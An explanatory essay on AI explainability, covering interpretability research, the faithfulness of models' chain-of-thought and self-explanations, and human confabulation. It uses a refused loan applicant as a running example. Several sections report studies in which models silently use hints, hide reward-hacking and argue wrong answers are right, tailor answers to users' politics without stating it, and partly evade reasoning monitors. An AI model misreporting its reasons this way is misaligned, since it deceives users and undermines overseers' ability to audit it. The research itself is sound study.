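In a real network, researchers first have to decide what the parts are. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more features than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated features. In 2023 Anthropic researchers wrote that the neuron was "not a natural unit for human understanding".

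Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large collection. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies them to an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and reports that 100 randomly chosen features were much easier to interpret than 100 randomly chosen neurons. But Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations also applies to an autoencoder, because it is a second model fitted to the first one afterwards. A feature may help reconstruct the activations even if the original model doesn't use it.

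In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence and that people can now understand most neurons directly. Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on faults in its design and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The cat-and-car neuron turned out to detect a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review.

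Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that language-model neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter at once, and that short descriptions can predict when they will fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers working with Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

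Critics question how much this achieves. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. That figure depends heavily on what counts as understanding.

A more specific objection is that explanations may involve too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of a model they tested, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed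 rose about twentyfold. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) favours studying neurons but concedes that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many for a person to interpret easily.

Both sides may be right, because someone can understand each of ten thousand neurons and still not follow what they do together. But partial understanding is already useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models, although the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months,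 such as finding out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Two networks can behave identically but contain different circuits, as the points system and the tiny network do. This is not a problem for an applicant if engineers can inspect the network her lender used. It is more troubling if a single network has several equally good descriptions.

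Suppose a computer calculates the points total, 2A + B + C, in one step. One analyst says that it adds three things: two points for income, one for history and one for debt. Another says that it adds two scores, one for income with history and one for income with debt, because

2A + B + C = (A + B) + (A + C).

Both descriptions give the right total for every applicant, but they divide it differently. The refused applicant's total is 2 + 0 + 0 in one and 1 + 1 in the other. No experiment on the total could show which description is correct, and if the computer never stores the separate parts, perhaps neither analyst has found *the* circuit.

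Learned features raise the same difficulty. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Many of their features were copies of single neurons. The rest differed between transcoders trained on the same network from different random starting points. Many of these remaining features were easy to interpret, so a feature that makes sense to people may still depend on the transcoder's random starting point.

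There is good reason to prefer neurons where they are readable, since a neuron is an actual part of the network. But using neurons doesn't settle which of them belong to a circuit. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still lack a clear account of what a circuit is. An engineer who traces a refusal has to decide how small an effect to ignore, and a lower threshold gives a larger circuit. Two circuits of different sizes can both be correct if each is reported with its threshold and the interventions that support it.

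### From a mechanism to a reason

Knowing a mechanism completely doesn't always tell us the reason for a decision. We know everything about the tiny loan network, but no part of it represents irresponsibility or poverty, so this knowledge doesn't answer Taylor's question about why credit history counts.

A larger model might have such a part. Suppose a language model reads the whole application, and a feature that researchers have labelled "poverty" becomes active when it reaches the short credit history. Engineers could suppress that feature and leave the credit history unchanged. If the model then approved the loan, they would have evidence that the history had counted against her as a sign of poverty. Taylor thought an applicant might need this kind of answer. It would also be a retrievable reason, because someone could recover, state and check it. The engineers would first have to make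 sure that the feature represented poverty and not something that often goes with it, such as living in a particular district.

The mechanism wouldn't show that poverty was a *good* reason to refuse her, or that the model considered it one. Engineers could trace every step from the feature to the output and still disagree about whether the model was an agent.

A reason may also be spread over many parts of a model. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts. A refusal could work the same way, with dozens of neurons for late rent, low savings and short jobs each adding a little. An engineer might summarise them as "signs of financial strain". To test the summary, the engineer could switch off the whole group, then separately switch off an equally large group of unrelated neurons.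 If only switching off the first group led to an approval, the applicant would have a reason she could dispute.

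## Models that give their own reasons

Few loan applicants have an engineer to examine the lender's model. If it is a language model, anyone can prompt it to explain its output, and it will respond in ordinary sentences. Researchers call such a response a *self-explanation*. Philosophers dispute whether a model can have reasons at all, but a self-explanation also contains claims about how the model reached an output, and researchers can sometimes check those claims.

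In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked a model's explanation of how it did a simple sum. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced the internal features that led to its answer. Two pathways worked in parallel. One made a rough estimate, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 and for a total near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the pathways produced 95.

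When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. They traced how it produced 95 again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude's explanation differs from its method because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights produced correct answers, with nothing in that process to make the two agree.

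They traced a more readable replacement model fitted to Claude, so their method is open to Rudin's objection to second models. It also gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they also intervened in Claude itself. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. When they swapped it for the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature does seem to do the adding.

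Claude's explanation still justifies the answer, since anyone can follow the schoolbook steps and confirm that 95 is right, but it misdescribes what Claude did. That hardly matters for a sum, but it could matter a great deal for a loan. A model might cite an applicant's short credit history and high debt, which justify a refusal under the lender's rule, when it had based the refusal on her surname.

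### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained the sum after it had answered. Since late 2024, developers have also released "reasoning models", which write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of what these models are really doing as "far from settled".

Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, a chain of thought can cause the answer, because a language model generates each word from all the text so far, including its own reasoning. But *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that it doesn't necessarily do so. The paper tests this by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and asking for an answer immediately. If the answer stops changing after two sentences out of ten, the model probably wrote the other eight to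 fit a conclusion it had already reached.

Suppose a model considers the applicant with sufficient income, a short history and high debt. It writes one sentence about each fact, in that order, and then refuses her. If it also refuses her when we cut the working after the first sentence, the sentences about history and debt may not have affected the decision. They could still describe the model's reasons accurately, because it might have taken both facts straight from her application form. Working that does cause an answer may also leave out something else that helped to cause it.

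A model's stated reasoning can look the same whether it is accurate or invented. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64. Its stated reasoning was faithful, and they found internal features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no evidence of the calculation inside the model. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result.

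### Hints that models use but don't mention

Tracing a short prompt in this way took a few hours of human effort, so most experiments use a simpler method. Researchers plant something that influences the answer and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. The suggestions changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention the suggestions.

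In 2025 Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

1. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer.
2. They asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or some invented metadata that contained an answer.
3. They kept the cases in which the model had used the hint.
4. They counted how many of those chains of thought mentioned it.

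Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For a more troubling group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its written reasoning would also report more in it. Mentions of hints increased at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. They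 often argued that the wrong answer was right.

These figures cover only cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, and they measure only whether the model mentioned the hint, so they don't show that three quarters of everything Claude wrote about its reasoning was false. Anthropic adds that the quizzes were artificial and easy enough for the models to answer without writing out any steps. On a harder task, a model might have to write a piece of information down to use it.

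### Newer models and less obvious cues

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with similar hints on 498 questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but that doesn't show that models have improved, because the rates depend heavily on how researchers classify responses and which text they read. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in the models' working about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers, which are normally all a refused applicant would see, only about 28.6%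 of the time.

Young suggests that models recognise the influence of a hint and then suppress it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which tested 11 models in December 2025, offers some support. In reply to a follow-up question, every model said in at least 97% of cases that it had noticed the hint. But these answers are also self-explanations, and the question was leading. They are good evidence only if the same models answer "no" when there was no hint.

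Outside experiments, the influence may be harder to spot than a sentence containing the answer. A lender's AI system might search the branch's email and find signs that the manager wants fewer young borrowers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, tested such influences on 15 open-weight models, including several released in 2026. In one scenario, a county board must vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model learns whether the user is liberal or conservative, either from the user's message or from a tool such as an email search. The information is either a plain summary or raw material, such as messages and browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference.

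Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. The working had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, because a model can note someone's politics in passing without recording that they shaped its answer. The share of all answers that followed the preference silently is then

(share that followed it) × (1 − share of those whose working stated the decision).

For example, if half the answers follow the preference, and the decision is stated in the working for 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference with no mention of the decision in the working.

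All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models to identify the preference from the raw material, each was right more than 80% of the time, so the models had not simply failed to understand it.

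They also tried telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. This reduced the difference in silent tailoring between tools and user messages for seven models and increased it for four. For some of the seven, it shrank mainly because the model began silently following preferences in the user's message too. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

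A second AI system that read the transcripts could partly detect the tailoring. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of that came from the materials and the final answer, and adding the chain of thought raised the score by at most about 0.02. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the chain of thought. When a preference arrives through a tool, an auditor may therefore learn more from what the model had read than from its stated reasoning.

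### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They asked each question ten times.

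One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and again answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%. In other pairs, models changed the facts instead, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates.

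Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no, and its errors had to lean the same way. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on two pairs, or 0.04%.

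In the hint experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out three quarters of the hints it used. This is compatible with its result on reversed questions, which reveal a problem only when a model contradicts itself often and in a consistent direction. The hint experiments start from cases in which something is known to have influenced the answer. A lender that tested its model only with reversed questions, such as which of two applicants is the better risk, could get an excellent result and still miss an influence that the model never mentions.

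A contradiction also doesn't prove that the model reached its answer first and then made up an argument. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then lead it to the wrong answer. In that case, its working would accurately show how it got from what it recalled to that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes detected the lean towards yes or no inside models before the reasoning began. But they call their evidence preliminary, and as with other probes, finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

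### Correct reports and grounded reports

These tests all measure whether a self-explanation is correct, but a correct one may still be a lucky guess. Suppose a lender trains a language model on old decisions made with its points system, in which income counts double, and then asks the model how much weight it gives each factor. The reply "income counts twice as much as the others" would be faithful. But the model may have learned from its training text that lenders care most about income, and it might give the same reply even if the lender had trained it to weigh debt most heavily.

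A self-report is *grounded* if the process it describes causes it. Researchers can test for this by changing something inside a model and checking whether its reports change accordingly. The Decoder's *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states* describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude that they might inject thoughts into its network. They then inserted either an activity pattern linked to a concept or, as a control, nothing. When they inserted a pattern taken from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it seemed to detect a thought about loudness or shouting. But the ability to detect inserted patterns was highly unreliable overall.

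Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied grounding by giving models preferences that they couldn't have guessed. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between products of some kind. "Prometheus", for example, chooses between hotels that differ in distance from the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. For each character, a computer drew five random weights p₁ to p₅ between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher total

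U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range. Someone with a weight of 100 for room size and −50 for noise would prefer a large, noisy hotel, which scores 50 if it is at the top of both ranges, to a small, quiet one at the bottom of both, which scores 0.

The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to answer only "A" or "B" as each character would. They never told it the weights or trained it to describe them. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it had weighed each attribute. They could then compare the weights the computer had drawn, the weights that best fitted the model's choices, and the weights the model reported. *Decision performance* is the correlation between the drawn and fitted weights, and *faithfulness* is the correlation between the fitted and reported weights.

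| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model therefore learned to choose well long before it could accurately report the preferences behind its choices. This may be because the information about preferences at first sat too late in the network for the parts that produce words to use it. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that this information sat five or six layers earlier in the later version of the model. A further experiment supports this explanation. A smaller model with 14 billion parameters couldn't report its preferences accurately after ordinary training, but it did markedly better when the researchers allowed only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers to change.

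Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't depend on reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, starting one model in each pair from the early version and the other from the late one. Both models chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. They used integrated gradients to score how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. If the same components are used for both, the two sets of scores should be similar. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the same pattern.

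To check that this reflected real causes, the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of their behaviour. This is much better evidence that the reports were grounded in those causes than a correct report would be.

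However, it comes from a narrow setting, with five numerical weights and small additions to a single family of models. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports without drawing on the process they describe. All the accurate models also came from one version of the model and all the inaccurate ones from another, so other differences between those versions may explain some of the difference in scores.

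### Training a model to predict its own changes

If a model doesn't report its reasons accurately without training, developers can train it to, but the training also changes the model. A lender might record how its model makes decisions, train it to describe that process, and end up with a model that describes how it used to decide.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined this problem using self-explanations that researchers can check by rerunning the model. They asked the model how its answer would change if they removed part of the input. In one task, this was a hint in a multiple-choice question. In another, it was an instruction that presented a Reddit story about a personal conflict in the first or third person, which can affect whether a model sides with the narrator. In the third, it was a description of the user's role, which can affect whether a model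 refuses a request.

1. They ran the original model, Qwen3-8B, with and without the removable part and recorded how its answers changed.
2. They trained the model to predict those recorded changes. To keep its behaviour roughly constant, they minimised (error in the explanations) + λ × (change in behaviour), where λ sets the strength of the second term.
3. The model's behaviour changed somewhat anyway, so they ran the trained model with and without the removable part and recorded its new behaviour.
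4. They compared its explanations with both records.

Where the two records disagreed, the explanations matched the model's new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals, even though training had rewarded explanations that matched the old record. The model had apparently learned to use some information about itself, and not just to memorise answers. When the researchers set λ to zero and let behaviour change freely, the effect reversed.

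They also copied internal activity from one question to another, at many places in the network, and measured the effects on both the answer and the explanation. Places that strongly affected one tended to strongly affect the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained with λ at zero. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that accurate reporters use the same internal components to choose and to report.

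The effect persisted in some harder tests. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's record with one from Meta's Llama 3.1, which agreed with it on only 53% of examples. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still matched its own behaviour better than either record. In another test, the researchers taught the model new answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain them, and its explanations of those answers were right 90.5% of the time.

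Guo and colleagues call their setting "deliberately narrow" because they trained and tested each model on one kind of removable part. They don't claim that the models are aware of their own thinking. A lender could train a model this way to predict what it would have decided if an applicant's debt had been low. The prediction would give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which the lender could check by running the model again. But it wouldn't reveal an influence that nobody had thought to ask about.

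### Reports that change with the wording

Without such training, self-reports can be unstable. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four leading models of late 2025 to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, giving a new reason each time. At every step, the models had to rate their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state, but it did nothing.

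After a model used the tool, its next rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The description alone produced the fall, even when the tool returned a neutral message. Two of the four models still showed the effect after being told to ignore such language and report only on task progress.

Szeider points out that the ratings might accurately reflect some internal state that wording can change. Either way, they were a poor guide to how the task was going. The ratings are reports of states rather than reasons, but wording could also affect the reasons a model gives. If a lender's software called one of its steps a "fairness check", a model might describe its decisions as fairer even if the step did nothing.

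In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) directly tested the reasons language models give when deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Lenders do this when they match an applicant to a credit file, and a wrong match could attribute someone else's debts to the applicant. The researchers asked three models, across ten datasets, which parts of the records had mattered and what changes would have reversed the decision. The self-explanations often varied with the wording of the request, were only weakly faithful, and agreed poorly with the counterfactual evidence.

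Post-hoc methods that queried the model repeatedly were significantly more trustworthy, but they needed a great deal of computation to run on language models. Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid that uses the self-explanation to decide where a post-hoc method should start its search. The hybrid gave explanations of similar quality to the post-hoc methods with as little as a tenth of the computation. This seems a sensible use of a self-explanation, because a wrong one wastes some computing time but does not become the final explanation.

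### Whether the usual tests apply

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing tests can establish whether self-explanations are faithful. Many of those tests rely on the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models violate each of them.

- The model assumption links the same predictions to the same reasoning. But a language model can give different answers and different explanations when someone runs it twice on the same input.
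- The prediction assumption links similar decisions on similar inputs to similar reasoning. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar.
- The linearity assumption lets researchers delete the supposedly important words and watch for a change. But a language model may go on labelling a review as positive after they have deleted every word that expresses an opinion, because it relies on what it learned in training.

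Asking for an explanation can also alter the decision, which makes it hard to study one without disturbing the other.

These are good reasons to distrust a single run, but researchers can address some of them by repeating the test. Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times, and Gema and colleagues ran every case three times and compared it with a version that contained no preference. The point about deleted words is weaker. If a model names words as its reason and gives the same answer without them, that counts against its explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

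They also argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That fits Claude's account of how it adds numbers, but is too strong as a general claim. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, a model came to report preferences that it could have known only through its own training, and the reports shared internal causes with its choices.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether self-explanations help people act, though they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The most useful self-explanation for the refused applicant is therefore one that she or the lender can test. If the model writes that low debt would have changed its decision, the lender can submit the same application with low debt several times and count the approvals. The applicant would need a record of everything the model had read to find out whether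 something else, such as an email from the branch manager, influenced the refusal.

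## Whether human reason-giving is any better

The refused applicant might wish that a loan officer had decided instead, because she could then ask the officer why. The officer would probably give a reason readily, but it might be wrong, since people are often mistaken about why they did something. Nobody could check it by observing the officer's thoughts. Some philosophers conclude that we hold machines to a higher standard of explanation than we hold people.

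### The equal opacity argument

Peters calls this reasoning the equal opacity argument. An influential version comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. In outline:

1. People often don't know what caused their decisions, and the reasons they give afterwards may not match the causes.
2. We still accept short, simplified reasons from officials, doctors and judges.
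3. How transparent a decision has to be should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what makes it.
4. Machines can supply accounts of their outputs that are about as good as the ones people give.
5. So we should accept such accounts from machines too, without insisting on seeing their inner workings.

In 2018, a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in law, medicine and finance, even if that made it somewhat less accurate. Responding to proposals like this, Zerilli and colleagues argue that nobody has ever required a judge to describe the workings of her brain. We accept an explanation based on her beliefs and aims, which may leave out other influences on her decision. A review they cite found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. A judge may also decide what outcome is fair and only then look for a precedent, and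 appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of a witness. In lending, a credit checker may form a view of an applicant within seconds, based on clothes and grooming.

They allow one exception. If machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, stricter rules for machines would probably be justified, to get the best out of them.

Buckner (2021), in *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, defends a more cautious version. Buckner argues that critics of neural networks compare them with a flattering picture of human thought, in which we can simply look inward and see what caused our actions. The paper concludes that networks have no basic interpretability problem that human minds don't share, but adds that there may still be good reasons to demand more of networks. This conclusion supports step 1 but does not settle step 5.

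*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that only the quality of a justification matters in law, because a person's motives are hidden too. Like Hadfield's, this standard wouldn't expose a bank that gave an acceptable reason to conceal its real one.

Step 4 is weaker than it looks. The machine accounts that Zerilli and colleagues have in mind include feature attributions, which give each factor a plus or minus score, and counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. As we have seen, attributions for a single refusal can vary with the user's settings. The comparison therefore depends on how often human and machine accounts are wrong, and the argument includes no figures for either.

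### Explaining choices one didn't make

Someone *confabulates* when they sincerely give a false or unfounded account of why they did something. The best-known evidence that healthy people do this comes from an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked why, they talked about the knit, weave or workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

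Petter Johansson and colleagues devised a more direct test in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at the time in about 13% of these cases, and in no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. In the other cases, people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details that only the wrong face had. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

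Buckner also cites evidence from patients who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres, often to control seizures. If researchers show only the right hemisphere an instruction to walk, the patient gets up. The left hemisphere, which handles most language, never received the instruction, so when asked why he got up, the patient may say that he wanted a Coke from the kitchen.

These experiments show that people can give a fluent reason for a choice without access to its cause, and without noticing that they lack it. The experiments don't show how often this happens in decisions that matter. No pair of stockings was better than another, so there was no good reason to prefer one, and the choice between faces was a matter of taste. A loan officer, by contrast, has a file that contains real grounds for refusal. Zerilli and colleagues say that people are "frequently mistaken" and conclude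 that human decisions are no more transparent than machine ones, but as Peters points out, this doesn't follow.

However, people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments with about 400 online participants each. Some participants immediately rated their understanding of a decision-maker from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), while others had to explain in detail how the decision-maker worked before giving their rating.

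| Decision | Human, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending (judge) | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job interviews (recruiter) | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans (radiologist) | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to projection, in which we assume that another person decides as we would. In a further experiment, people rated their understanding of a radiologist 1.06 points lower after trying to explain it, but only 0.36 points lower if they had first described how they differed from a radiologist. This is a good reason not to trust our sense that we understand judges. But the experiment measured what people outside a profession believe about it, and a colleague who has worked with a judge for ten years might be able to predict her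 sentences.

### Knowing the reason but not why it counted

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons*, argues that much of the psychology of confabulation confuses the reasons for which people act with other forces that motivate them. Sandis claims that people can often say correctly which consideration they acted on while being largely unaware of why they took it to be a reason.

Suppose a shopper chose the stockings on the right because they seemed the softest, and they seemed softest only because she had felt them last. If she says "they were the softest", she is wrong about the stockings and unaware that their position influenced her, but she has correctly reported her motivating reason. Similarly, a loan officer may be right that she refused an applicant because of a short credit history, without realising that she would have overlooked the short history in someone with a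 different accent.

This reply doesn't help with the switched photographs, because someone who praises the earrings on a face they rejected is not reporting what they acted on. Where the reply applies, it weakens step 1, since the officer's reason is true but incomplete. Sandis notes that everyday reports of reasons affect how we describe actions for moral and legal purposes, including what someone intended. But the applicant still doesn't learn why her credit history counted. Taylor thought she might need to know this, and in this case the discrimination lies in why it counted.

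Someone else may be able to find out why a person made a decision. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that we know a good deal about the social norms behind human decisions, which makes them more intelligible than a machine's even when the person deciding can't give the reason. A regulator who knows that prejudice against certain accents is common can look for it in a decision-maker's files. An auditor can search a model's decisions for patterns too, but may have less idea what to look for, since few people would think to check whether the model marked down applications submitted on a Tuesday.

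### Peters on reasons as commitments

Peters accepts that people confabulate but argues that the equal opacity argument overlooks how giving a reason affects what people do later. When an officer says "I refused her because her credit history was short", she gives other people grounds to expect that she will treat short histories as a reason for refusal in future, and they will criticise her if she doesn't. Philosophers call it *mindshaping* when ascribing a belief or reason to ourselves makes us think and act more like someone who has it. Brandom's account of commitments is similar, but Peters also makes the psychological claim that people actually adjust their conduct to fit their words.

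1. Someone who states a reason takes on a commitment to think and act in line with it.
2. Upbringing, education and the prospect of criticism lead people to keep such commitments fairly well, though not perfectly.
3. So a stated reason can help to cause later decisions, even if it played no part in the first one. An explanation that began as a mistake can become a good guide to what the person will do.
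4. A separate explanation program has no effect on the model it describes, so its mistakes remain until a programmer finds them.
5. So human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of opaque models, and the equal opacity argument fails.

To illustrate step 4, Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that wrongly cites age because the two are correlated. However long the program cites age, the model will keep using ethnicity, whereas a human official who cited age would be under pressure to start using it. Engineers could in theory force a model to conform to its explanations. Peters assumes for the sake of argument that the most accurate models are opaque, and replies that this would sacrifice the accuracy that was the reason for using an opaque model. It would also make the model redundant, as Rudin's argument about perfect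 explanations implies.

The evidence for steps 2 and 3 comes partly from later experiments on choice blindness. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, those who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate political statements and then misled some of them about which view they had endorsed. Many didn't notice and defended the opposite view. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

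Peters also appeals to ordinary life. If a recruiter rejects an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone no more experienced, people accuse her of inconsistency rather than just concluding that experience matters to her only sometimes. Such accusations are fairly rare, which Peters takes as a sign that people mostly act consistently with the reasons they give.

Even an expert's unexplained intuition may have reasons behind it. A doctor can learn a rule deliberately, practise it until it becomes automatic and eventually forget it. Peters contrasts this with a network that found its own correlations in data, but concedes that people absorb stereotypes the same way they absorb good professional habits.

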